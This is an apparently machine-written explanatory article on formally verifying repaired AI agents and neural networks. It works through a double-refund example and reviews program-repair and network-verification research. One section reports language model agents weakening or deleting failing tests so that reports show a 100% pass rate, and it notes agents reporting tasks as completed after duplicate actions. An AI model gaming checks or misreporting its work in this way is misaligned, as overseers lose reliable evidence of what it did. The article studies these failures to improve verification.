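# Formal verification of repaired AI agents against known failures

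## How a failing test can lead to a proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precise statement of what it should do. Engineers have used it for decades on circuits, communication protocols and other designs in which a rare error is expensive, but its use on AI agents is more recent. An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some agents are neural networks that steer a vehicle. Many newer ones use a large language model to choose actions, which it carries out by calling tools such as a database or a payment service.

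When an agent fails a test or causes an incident, its developers normally repair it by changing its weights, its rules or the code around it. They ordinarily rerun the failed case to check that it no longer fails. They can also try to prove a stronger claim, that neither this failure nor others like it can occur in a mathematical model of the repaired system. Whether the deployed agent behaves the same way also depends on how well the model fits the agent and its surroundings, which calculations within the model cannot establish.

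A small invented example of an agent handling a refund shows the whole procedure. AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025) describes a commercial voice agent that does this job, looking up a caller's order and processing a refund. Suppose a customer returns headphones that cost 80 euros to an online shop. The shop's agent asks the payment service to refund 80 euros. The service pays, but its reply never arrives and the call times out. The agent treats the timeout as a failure and asks again. The service pays another 80 euros and confirms the payment, so the shop has now refunded 160 euros on an 80-euro order.

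### Recording the trace

The developers begin with the failing case, the recorded run in which the agent did something it should not have done. They need the run's trace, its sequence of states and actions.

| Event | What the agent sees | Money that has left the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests a refund of 80 | Nothing yet | 80 |
| The call times out | Timeout | 80 |
| Agent requests a refund of 80 again | Success | 160 |

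The right-hand column has to come from the payment service's ledger, because only the ledger records the 160 euros. The agent's own log shows one attempt that apparently failed and one that worked, which looks like a correct refund. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response channel, through which the agent learns about an action, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the world. When a call times out after dispatch, the action can take effect without the agent receiving a response.

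This matters because agents seldom notice the problem. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine language models in a sandbox of six simulated services, injected faults such as timeouts and server errors, and graded 25,930 runs against a ledger of what had happened. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate action, the agent reported the task as completed. The sandbox's refund tool was safe to repeat, so the duplicates were other actions, such as emails, tickets and deployments. Developers who relied on the agents' reports would have missed most of their failing cases.

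A timeout looks the same to the agent whether the service never carried out the request, carried it out but lost the answer, or is still processing it. A usable trace therefore records both the timeout and what happened to the request.

### Stating the property

A trace describes only one run, so somebody has to choose a property, which is a precise statement of what must hold in every run. If the trace shows an agent sending the same refund twice, requiring that the total refunded on an order never exceed what the customer paid is better than just forbidding repeated refunds. Forbidding repeats would block two legitimate refunds of 20 euros for two identical items on one order, and it would allow a refund of 80 euros followed by one of 50 even if together they exceeded what the customer paid.

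Statements of this kind are safety properties, which Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) describe in *Model Checking* as "nothing bad happens". They contrast these with liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. The refund property is only a safety property, so an agent that refuses every refund satisfies it. A shop that also wants customers to receive refunds has to specify that separately.

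Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, define a safety property for language model agents as a formula of temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The formula is true or false of the trace that a plan produces. Their survey of 38 studies identifies writing such formulas as the field's bottleneck. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A wrong translation is dangerous because a checker can prove that a repaired system satisfies it.

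Once the developers have the property, they can also define the family of cases they want to exclude. This family contains every run in which refunds on a single order add up to more than the customer paid, regardless of their amounts, sequence or outcomes. The 160-euro run is one example. In every case, the agent sends a refund without counting the money that has already gone out or may have gone out. The family does not include refunds to the wrong customer or for goods that were never returned, so a proof about the family does not cover them.

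### Building the model

The abstract model is a simplified mathematical description of the agent and its surroundings. For this example, it needs only the sum paid for the order, the refunds the agent has requested, the money paid out, and a list of the steps that can change them.

The language model is hard to represent because nobody can specify in a few lines what it will do next. The usual solution is to let the agent in the abstract model request a refund of any amount at any time. Such a model is an over-approximation, meaning that it permits everything the real system could do and perhaps more, so if the model is safe, the real system is too. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) likewise treats the language model as a non-deterministic adversary. A proof of this kind does not depend on the prompt or the version of the language model, so it still holds if either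 is replaced.

A model that allows more behaviors than the real system may contain violations that the system could never produce. These are called spurious counterexamples, and the developers must add detail to the model to rule them out.

The payment service is treated in the same way as the agent. A request can succeed, fail or time out, and after a timeout the money may have gone already, may go later or may never go. Leaving out the late payment would hide the case in which Li measured far more duplicates. When a request had taken effect and only the answer was missing, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked for the payment before trying again. When the request was still in progress, the same check found nothing, and they duplicated it in 56% of runs.

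The model should be able to reproduce the failing case before anyone attempts a repair. Here, it can reproduce a request for 80, a timeout after the money has gone, and a second request for 80. If the model made that sequence impossible, the proof would be easy but would not show that the repair prevents the failure.

### Two repairs

Both repairs in the example use a guard, a program outside the language model that allows or denies each action before the agent carries it out. Repair A denies any call that exactly repeats the last one. When the developers rerun the old test, the guard stops the second request for 80 euros and the test passes.

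Repair A is still wrong because it was fitted to one trace, and ordinary variation in the agent's behaviour defeats it. After the timeout, the agent might decide that a partial refund is fairer and request 50 euros. The guard allows this because it isn't a repeat, and the agent refunds a total of 130 euros on an 80-euro order. The agent might also look up the order between the two requests. The last call is then the look-up, so the guard allows the second request for 80 euros, as before. This could easily happen, since the strongest models in Li's runs overwhelmingly checked the current state after a timeout before doing anything else.

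Repair B keeps books. For each order the guard holds two totals, the amount refunded and the amount pending. It enters a refund as pending before the request goes out, as some real guards do; Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, call the entry a dispatch reservation. The rule for a new refund of amount x is

refunded + pending + x ≤ paid.

If the payment service confirms the refund, the guard moves x from pending to refunded. If the service confirms that the refund failed, the guard removes x. After a timeout, the guard leaves x pending.

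In the failing case, the guard allows the first request because 0 + 0 + 80 is no more than 80, and the pending total becomes 80. The timeout does not change this total. The guard denies the second request because it would bring the sum to 160. It also denies the request for 50, which would bring the sum to 130, and a look-up in between does not change the outcome.

An agent may need to leave a timed-out refund pending, because checking whether the money has gone does not always make it safe to send the request again. Li proves this by comparing two cases for an agent that checks, finds nothing and retries. In the first, the original request never takes effect. In the second, it takes effect after a long delay. Every check gives the same result in both cases until the delay ends, so an agent that eventually retries in the first case also retries in the second, and the refund is issued twice.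 The argument fails only if there is a known limit on how long a request can be in progress. Guessing a limit does not help much. In the experiments with late requests, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying produced a duplicate.

There are two legitimate ways out of the pending state. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry as justified if authoritative evidence shows that the original attempt ended without effect and cannot take effect later. With that evidence, the guard may strike out the pending refund. The paper also accepts a retry under an idempotency key, a label on the request by which the service recognises a repeat and ignores it. With a key, the agent can resend the same refund under its existing entry. If the shop has neither, a customer whose refund never went through will wait until a person looks into it, and Repair B has replaced a double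 payment with a missing one. Most shops would accept that, but the property does not determine which failure is preferable.

### Proving the invariant

The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that is true in every initial state and stays true after any step from any state where it is true, so it always holds. To prove a property, one looks for an invariant that implies it. Lamport (2018) sets out this rule in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance*.

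The property itself is rarely such a formula, and the refund example shows why. Try "refunded is at most paid". An order with 80 paid, 80 refunded and another 80 pending satisfies it, yet a single confirmation takes the refunded total to 160. Repair B would never let an order get into that state, but the step-by-step argument considers every state that satisfies the formula, whether or not the system can reach it. The formula has to become stronger, and what it lacks is the pending money. The invariant that works is

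0 ≤ refunded + pending ≤ paid.

Checking it takes one line for the start and one for each kind of step.

| Step | Change in the books | Effect on refunded + pending |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both totals are 0 | It is 0, and the sum paid is not negative |
| Dispatch of x | Pending rises by x | It rises by x, and the guard has checked that the result is at most the sum paid |
| Success | x moves from pending to refunded | None |
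| Failure | Pending falls by x | It falls by x, and stays at 0 or above because x was part of it |
| Timeout | None | None |

Trying to prove the lower bound exposes a gap in Repair B's rule. Suppose the agent mistakenly requests a refund of −50 euros. The rule allows it, since −50 is less than 80, and the recorded sum drops to −50. A request for 130 euros now passes, because −50 + 130 is 80. If the payment service then rejects the negative request and honours the other, the shop pays out 130 euros. Anyone who attempts the proof will find this problem at the dispatch line, where the sum falls below zero, and see that the guard must also require x to be positive. A test suite based on the original incident would probably not have included a negative amount. With every amount positive, the failure line is sound too, because the remaining pending refunds and the refunded total are all zero or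 more.

The invariant is about the guard's records, but the property is about money, so the proof still has to connect the two. Every euro that has left belongs to a refund still in the records, either as refunded or as pending, so the money out is at most refunded + pending, which is at most the sum paid. This argument depends on three facts about the guard's surroundings: every refund passes through the guard, one request moves money at most once, and a refund that the guard has removed from its records as failed never pays out. These facts hold in the model because the developers wrote them into it.

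The argument doesn't use the figure of 80 euros or assume a limit on the number of requests. By induction, the invariant holds after any number of steps, so the proof covers requests for any amounts, in any order, with any mix of successes, failures and timeouts.

### How a real run can escape

Suppose the customer gets tired of waiting and telephones the shop. A clerk opens the payment provider's website and refunds the 80 euros by hand. The guard's records still show no completed or pending refund, so when the agent reaches the case and requests 80 euros, the guard allows it, and the shop has now refunded 160 euros. The proof is still correct, but the table of steps it covers did not include the clerk's action. Had the developers included it, the proof would have failed, and they would have had to send the clerk's refunds through the guard or have the guard read the provider's ledger.

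The other way the failure can get past the proof is harder to notice. The code that reports outcomes from the payment service to the guard may treat every error, including a timeout, as a failure. Suppose the agent requests an 80-euro refund and the money is sent, but the call times out. The guard then removes the refund from its totals, which return to zero, so it allows the second request. This repeats the original failing case step for step, on a system with a valid proof that it cannot happen. Correcting the code for timeouts alone may not be enough, because some server errors in Li's sandbox were also returned after the action had taken effect. Those errors led even the strongest models to duplicate actions in 8% of runs.

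The two stories correspond closely to the conditions Sankar and colleagues attach to their guarantee: the guard's observations must reflect the real environment, and every consequential call must pass through the guard. The remaining assumption, that one request moves money only once, can also fail if the network delivers a request twice. The standard protection is an idempotency key.

Suppose the model over-approximates the real system, meaning that it includes every real run, and the property expresses the intended requirement. Then a proof that no run of the model violates the property shows that no real run violates the requirement. Verification tools establish that the model's runs satisfy the property. Whether the model includes every real run depends on a network, a payment provider, some code and a clerk, and the evidence for it comes from documentation, code review, testing and monitoring.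 Both escapes are real runs that the model left out.

### What the tools deliver

A person can check five lines of arithmetic by hand, but realistic models have many more variables and steps, so developers use either a model checker or a proof assistant, which offer rather different things.

A model checker is a program that searches every reachable state of a finite model for a violation of a property. The user supplies the model and the property but does not need to find an invariant. If the property fails, most model checkers return a counterexample, which is a concrete trace that leads to the violation. Clarke and colleagues remark that some people use model checking for this feature alone. Given Repair A, a model checker would produce a trace like the refund of 80 followed by one of 50, without anyone having to think of it.

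The difficulty is the number of states. To make the refund model finite, one has to fix the sum paid, for instance at 80 euros, and the smallest unit of money. A state consists of the refunded total and the list of pending amounts. Under Repair B, the books can be in 187 different states if amounts move in steps of ten euros, and in more than 900 million if they move in steps of one euro. Clarke and colleagues call this growth, the state explosion, the major problem of the method, and name abstraction as one of the main remedies. A coarse abstraction is enough here. The model drops the individual refunds, keeps only the refunded and pending totals, and allows any part of the pending total to succeed or fail at any time. This permits more than the real guard does, so it is again an over-approximation, and it has only 3,321 states. The answer still covers only orders of 80 euros with amounts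 in whole euros, and an order of 81 euros needs another run.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. It can confirm the refund argument for every sum paid and any number of pending refunds without visiting states one by one, but a person or another program has to supply the invariant and the reasoning. A failed attempt is also less informative, since the system may be unsafe or the invariant may just be too weak.

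Finding the right invariant is hard even for experts. Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, rechecked three of his old specifications with TLC, its model checker. Each contained a formula that he had believed to be an inductive invariant, and random checking showed that none of them was. He checked randomly because even a small model had too many states to check in full. A classic algorithm with three processes had about 16 trillion candidate starting states. Random checking can show that a formula is not an inductive invariant but, as Lamport notes, failing to find an error proves nothing.

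### Why clean reruns are weaker evidence

Most developers check a repair in a simpler way, by running the agent again to see whether the failure comes back. With an ordinary program, one rerun of the failing case, called a regression test, would show whether that case is fixed. Language model agents behave partly at random, so one clean run is weak evidence, and developers need to know how many are enough.

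If the agent fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which for large n is about 3/n because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and no number of clean runs lowers it to zero.

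The simple formula assumes that runs are independent, and its bound can be too low when they are not. Two of the models in Li's study, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, produced no duplicates in about 200 runs each after faults that a prompt check could resolve. The formula would put the upper bound on their duplicate rate at about 1.5%, but Li's interval reaches 9% because many of the runs were variants of the same few tasks and so provided less information than independent runs would have.

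The bound also applies only to the situation the developers tested. When the request was still in progress, the same two models' duplicate rates rose from zero to 68% and 25%. Much smaller changes can also affect the results. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, a timed-out call with one valid idempotency key and one invalid one. When the prompt described the invalid key as an "Alternative key string", the model retried safely with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the prompt described it as a "Candidate recovery key", the model did so in only 10 of 40.

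The proof for Repair B holds whatever the wording, because its model lets the agent request anything. Reruns can instead test the proof's assumptions. A scripted replay of the original incident could use the real guard and a payment service that pays but sends no reply. The first run would expose the code that records timeouts as failures, because the shop would again pay out the second 80 euros.

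## 2000 to 2015: repairing programs from counterexamples

In the refund example, a person decided how much detail the model needed and which rule the guard should follow. Two methods from the 2000s automate these decisions, and later work on neural networks and AI agents builds on both. Each method repeatedly uses a counterexample to choose the next change. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) changes the model until it is precise enough to give an answer. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) changes the program until the checker finds no more counterexamples.

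### Refining the model

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (CEGAR; Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) automated the removal of spurious counterexamples, which occur in a model but not in the system it describes. Engineers had mostly removed them by adding detail to the model by hand. The CEGAR program builds a coarse model and runs a model checker on it. If the model is safe, so is the system. If the checker returns a counterexample, the program tries to replay it on the detailed description of the system. If the replay succeeds, the fault is real and the program stops. If it fails, the counterexample is spurious, so the program adds enough detail to the model to rule it out and runs the checker again.

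For the guard from Repair B and an order of 80 euros, suppose the coarse model records only the money that has left the shop. The model leaves out the guard's books, so it must include the possibility that the guard allows any request.

| Round | What the model records | Counterexample | Replay on the full guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Money paid out | A refund of 80 succeeds, then another refund of 80 succeeds | The guard denies the second request because it has already recorded 80 as refunded |
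| 2 | Money paid out and the refunded total | A refund of 80 times out, the agent requests 80 again, and both payments go through | The guard denies the second request because 80 is pending |
| 3 | Money paid out, the refunded total and the pending total | None | Not needed |

Both counterexamples are spurious, and the third model is detailed enough to prove the property. The loop has identified the pending money that the failed invariant "refunded is at most paid" left out. If the guard still accepted negative amounts, the third round would instead produce a trace such as a request for −50 euros followed by one for 130. That trace would replay successfully, so the developers would have a real fault to repair.

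Adding one forgotten variable at a time resembles an earlier method by Robert Kurshan, which Clarke and colleagues credit. Their own, finer method puts the system's states into groups, treats each group as one state of the coarse model, and splits a group when a counterexample turns out to be spurious. One of their examples has 12 states in four groups of three, and the coarse model contains a path through all four groups. The replay stops at state 9, in the third group, because state 9 has no step into the fourth. The coarse model includes a step between those groups only because state 7, also in the third group, has one, but no run can reach state 7. Putting states 7 and 9 in separate groups removes the false path.

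There are usually many ways to split a group, and finding the one that adds the fewest new groups is NP-hard, so the program uses a reasonably good split instead. For a finite system and a safety property, the loop always ends because a group with only one state can't be split further.

The researchers tried the method on the design of a Fujitsu multimedia processor, which had about 350 variables and which two leading model checkers had failed to handle. The new program left out 144 variables at the start, refined its model three times and found a previously unknown bug. Fujitsu's engineers had already simplified the design used in the replay by hand, so "real" here means real in that simplified design, the most detailed description the checker had.

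### Searching for the program

CEGAR leaves the system as it is. CEGIS looks for a new program p that satisfies a property φ on every input x:

∃p ∀x φ(p, x).

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) applied the method to programs with holes the programmer had left for a solver to fill. The name CEGIS appears two years later in *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík), which extended the method to concurrent programs.

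The loop replaces one hard question with two easier ones. A synthesizer searches for a program that works on a short list of inputs. A verifier then searches for any input on which that program fails. If the verifier finds one, the loop adds it to the list and the synthesizer searches again.

Suppose the shop's developers know roughly what the guard's rule should look like. It should allow a refund of x euros on an 80-euro order if

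a × refunded + b × pending + x ≤ c,

where a and b are each 0 or 1, and c is 0 or 80. The property is that the guard allows a refund exactly when that refund, plus everything already refunded or pending, comes to at most 80 euros. The list of inputs starts with the failing case, in which 80 euros are pending and the agent requests another 80.

| Round | Candidate that works on the list | New counterexample from the verifier |
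|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = 0, b = 0, c = 0 | Nothing refunded or pending, request for 80: wrongly denied |
| 2 | a = 0, b = 1, c = 80 | 80 refunded, request for 80: wrongly allowed |
| 3 | a = 1, b = 1, c = 80 | None |

The third candidate is Repair B. With amounts in whole euros, there are 265,680 combinations of refunded total, pending total and request, and three of them were enough to determine the rule.

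The candidate in round 1 fixes the failing case by denying every refund. This satisfies the original safety property but violates the requirement that the guard allow legitimate refunds, so the candidate is rejected.

In an example this small, the rule can be read almost directly from the property. Solar-Lezama and colleagues worked on problems where it is harder to see. One task was to find the rightmost 0 in a binary word. The programmer wrote a slow, obvious program that examines the bits one by one, and a fast one-line formula with two constants missing. The solver filled in 0 and 1, and the verifier proved that the two programs give the same result for every word of the chosen length. On a larger task, the solver completed the hardest part of the AES encryption standard in about an hour.

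The loop needed few inputs even when the number of possible inputs was enormous. A program that reverses a 64-bit word has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, but the loop finished in 59 rounds. Across the benchmarks it took between 3 and 511 rounds, and the count grew with the number of unknown bits in the program rather than the number of possible inputs.

The loop has to end if there are finitely many inputs, since every counterexample is new. It can also end because the synthesizer finds no candidate, in which case the programmer knows that the holes are in the wrong places. Whether the loop ends for neural networks, whose inputs are usually treated as real numbers, later became a research question.

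### Repair without a verifier

CEGIS needs a property for the verifier to check. Most software doesn't come with one, but it often comes with tests. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced a repair system, later known as GenProg, that needs only the program, a test it fails and some tests it passes. GenProg makes many variants by deleting, inserting and swapping statements, taking any new statements from elsewhere in the same program. It keeps and recombines the variants that pass more tests, and stops when one passes them all. It repaired ten C programs, totaling 63,000 lines, in under 200 seconds on average.

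In terms of the CEGIS loop, GenProg has a synthesizer and a fixed list of inputs but no verifier. Weimer and colleagues knew that a wrong repair could therefore pass the tests. Their introductory example is a program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, it prints the right answer but then never stops. A variant that just prints the second number and exits passes that test, but given 1071 and 1029, it prints 1029 instead of 21. To guard against such repairs, they included tests for the behaviour that the repair should preserve, so the repair's correctness depended heavily on how good those tests were.

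A later evaluation reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked those patches, along with patches from two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removed the defect.

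| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches equivalent to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches fixed only two of the 105 bugs. Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the defect in each patch they judged incorrect, so those judgments are well supported.

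The 304 GenProg patches that were not even plausible passed because the test scripts checked too little. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error and did not check the image it produced. The test script for PHP was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so if the patch crashed the script, the system could count the crash as a pass.

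### Why deleting code can pass

The plausible patches did pass the tests, but most of them amounted to deleting a statement or a block of code, or to making a function return early. This works when the failing test is the only one that exercises some feature, because removing the feature removes the failure and no other test checks for the feature.

For example, libtiff had a check for integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, but the check sometimes rejected valid input. One test covered this error, but none covered input that the check should reject. The patches deleted the check. They passed every test but reopened an old security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary work, such as decompressing files.

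Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality, to test how far deletion alone could go. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for two. An agent's developers could similarly respond to the double refund by removing the refund tool, and the replay of the incident would then pass every time.

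To see whether better tests would help, the researchers reran GenProg with corrected scripts and new tests that exposed its earlier mistakes. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. They added a test for each of the two bugs and ran it again, and this time it produced no patches. The researchers were in effect doing a verifier's job by hand, and their counterexamples eliminated the bad patches, but GenProg still found no correct one. One likely reason is that GenProg's edits could rarely express the right repair. A later system with a richer set of edits could express correct patches for 20 of the bugs, and GenProg could do so for only three of those.

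### Testing patches on unseen tests

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the same weakness in a controlled experiment. They collected 998 faulty student programs from six assignments in an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the requirements and one generated mostly by a tool that analysed a correct solution. They gave the repair system one suite and judged its patches with the other.

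Every GenProg patch had to pass all the instructor's tests, but the median patch passed only 75.0% of the tests not used in the repair, and the mean was 68.7%. Test suites with better coverage led to better patches. RSRepair (tested under its original name, TrpAutoRepair) often worsened programs that already passed most of their tests. Shrinking GenProg's patches to the smallest change that still passed made no difference, and choosing the answer by a vote among several patches' outputs barely helped.

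In one of their cases, a student's program was supposed to return the median of three numbers but failed on 2, 0 and 1. GenProg, working from the generated tests, added a rule that if the second number is smaller than the first, the program may return the third. This gives the right answer for 2, 0 and 1, and no other test in the suite had a second number smaller than the first. But for 6, 2 and 8, the patched program returns 8, while the original correctly returned 6.

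The instructor's solutions to these assignments were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the percentages may not apply to large systems. The study by Qi and colleagues covers large systems but has no separate test suite of this kind. Despite these different weaknesses, both studies found that passing the tests was poor evidence of a correct repair. The students' own final versions also failed many of the unseen tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the automatic patches.

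### Agents that change the tests

Unlike GenProg, language model agents can often change the tests they have to pass. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) studied a system of such agents that wrote tests for the user interface of a business application, ran them and repaired the ones that failed. Over 126 days, the system produced 300 reports on ten families of test scenarios. In seven of those families, every remaining test passed by the end of the repairs.

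In two of the seven successful families, the agent succeeded by weakening or deleting a test. One test required a value to equal 5, and after several failed attempts the agent changed it to require only that the value not be empty or zero. In the other family, the agent deleted a navigation test that it could not repair, and the final report showed a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests. Counting these two families as failures lowers the success rate from 70% to 50%. The rates are rough because they come from a single prototype and ten families, which Lee classified alone. But the two incidents are clear, and a count of passing tests would have recorded both as successes. An agent that has to produce a proof can similarly make its task easier by weakening the theorem.

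Lee recommends that a person review any change that weakens a test or reduces the number of tests. This protects the existing tests, but the repair that deleted the overflow check passed tests that nobody had weakened. A repair therefore needs a property that covers both the input that exposed the fault and other inputs that would fail for the same reason. The property must also state what has to keep working, because otherwise a repair that disables the feature would satisfy it.

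Such properties are rare in practice, which is the usual objection to relying on them. Smith and colleagues counted 4,685 Python-related packages in the Debian operating system's main collection in 2014, and only 43 used the most popular library for writing properties into Python code. A complete specification of a large program would take a lot of work, but repairing a known failure requires much less. For the refund agent, one sentence about which refunds to allow was enough to reject both the guard that denies every refund and the guard that loses track of completed refunds.

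## From 2017: changing a neural network's weights with a guarantee

A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, rather than on statements that a repair program could delete or swap. A training program adjusts the weights until the network does well on examples. Developers who find a failing case can train the network further with that case included, but the extra training proves nothing and may spoil answers that used to be right. Since 2021, researchers have been able to calculate new weights together with a proof that a property holds, either for a list of inputs or for a whole region of them.

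### A violation without a remedy

Programs that verify networks came before programs that repair them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a verifier for networks whose nodes use the relu function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Forty-five small networks, totalling less than three megabytes, could replace that table. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", and weak and strong turns to the left and right. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault between the tested points.

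Each relu node is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving 0. With every node's setting fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input that produces those settings violates the property. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of settings. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by temporarily letting nodes break the relu rule and correcting them one at a time. It splits the search into an "on" case and an "off" case only for nodes that it has had to correct repeatedly. Often it needed to split on only about a tenth of the nodes. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

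The researchers checked ten properties, some of them on more than 40 networks. Most held, although a few checks ran out of time and the arithmetic used rounded numbers, which leaves a small gap in the proofs. Two properties failed. One stated that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property needed changing rather than the networks.

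Property 8 requires the network to advise "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the two aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advice was "weak left". After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input on which one network did neither. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. Reluplex could find a failing input but could not calculate which weights to change. Each of the ten properties also concerns only a single piece of advice, and none states that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision.

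### Freezing the switches

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to calculate the change. A tiny network with one input x illustrates the obstacle they had to get around. It has two hidden nodes, with values relu(x) and relu(x − 1), and output weights of 1 and −3:

N(x) = relu(x) − 3 relu(x − 1).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, where the second node switches on, and then falls to −1 at x = 2.

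Suppose a developer changes the second node to relu(2x − 1). Its value now rises twice as fast, but the node also switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. A hidden weight therefore controls both the slope of a piece and where it begins, which makes the weight's effect on any one input erratic. At x = 0.75, raising this weight from 1 changes nothing until the weight reaches 4/3, when the node switches on and the output starts to fall. In a large network, one change can switch many nodes on or off, and finding weights that repair even a single layer is NP-hard.

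Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by keeping two copies of the network. The first copy never changes and is used only to determine which nodes are on for a given input. The second copy uses those results to compute the output, and the repair changes only this copy's weights. Before the repair, the copies are identical, so the pair gives the same outputs as the original network.

With the switches frozen, each node in the second copy either passes its sum on or gives 0, whatever the new weights are. Everything between the repaired layer and the output is then multiplication by constants and addition. If Δ is the list of changes to one layer's weights, the new output is

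N′(x) = N(x) + J(x) Δ,

where J(x) is a table of constants that the computer can work out from the input and the old weights. The equation is exact for changes of any size. It holds for only one layer at a time, because changing two layers would multiply one unknown by another.

Repairing a list of failing cases now becomes a linear program, the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities while minimizing a linear quantity. Each failing case contributes the inequalities that its new output must satisfy, and the quantity minimized is the total size of the changes. Fast solvers for such problems have existed for decades. If the solver finds no solution, this proves that no change to that layer of the second copy can repair all the cases.

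Without these restrictions, repair is the CEGIS problem with weights in place of a program, and it is much harder. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) attributes the difficulty to multiplication. In verification, only the inputs are unknown, and the network multiplies them by fixed weights. When the weights are also unknown, the network multiplies unknowns together, and Wurm places the repair problem in a complexity class beyond those used for ordinary verification. Freezing the switches and changing only one layer removes all of these products.

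### From one point to an interval

Suppose the output of the tiny network must be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 2. The known failure is x = 1.75, where the output is −0.5. The developers decide to change only the two output weights, by d₁ and d₂. These weights do not affect the switches, so the example needs no second copy.

At x = 1.75 the hidden values are 1.75 and 0.75, so the repair has to satisfy

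−0.5 + 1.75 d₁ + 0.75 d₂ ≥ 0.

If the size of the change is measured as |d₁| + |d₂|, the smallest change that passes the regression test adds 0.5/1.75 = 2/7 to the first weight, which has more effect on the output, and leaves the second alone. The repair works for inputs up to 1.75, where the output is now exactly 0. But every input between 1.75 and 2 still fails, and the output at x = 2 is −3/7.

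To repair the whole interval, the developers use the fact that the output consists of straight pieces, one from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 2. A straight line whose two ends are at or above 0 cannot dip below 0 in between. It is therefore enough to impose the property at the corners 0, 1 and 2. The output at 0 is always 0, and the other two corners require

1 + d₁ ≥ 0 and −1 + 2d₁ + d₂ ≥ 0.

The cheapest solution adds 1/2 to the first weight. Three calculations have now proved the property for infinitely many inputs.

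| x | Original output | Point repair (d₁ = 2/7) | Interval repair (d₁ = 1/2) | Alternative (d₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 9/7 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1.75 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −1 | −3/7 | 0 | 0 |

The interval repair also raises the output at x = 1 from 1 to 1.5, although that output needed no repair. The last column shows a repair that adds 1 to the second weight instead. It changes the weights twice as much, but it leaves the outputs unchanged for x from 0 to 1 and changes them less for x between 1 and 2. The smallest change to the weights is not always the smallest change in behaviour. Developers who want to keep the old output at x = 1 have to add that as a constraint.

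In larger networks, the same argument covers flat slices and solid regions. The frozen copy fixes where the pieces meet, so the repair cannot move their corners, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call key points. Repairing a hidden layer can make the output jump where two pieces meet. If the second node of the example computed 2x − 1 but kept its old switch, its value would jump from 0 to 1 at x = 1. The method therefore checks each shared corner once for every piece that touches it.

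### What the repairs did to other inputs

In three experiments, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the failing cases. They measured how much each method worsened the network's performance on inputs that had not needed repair. In two of the experiments, they also measured whether the repair carried over to unseen inputs of the failing kind.

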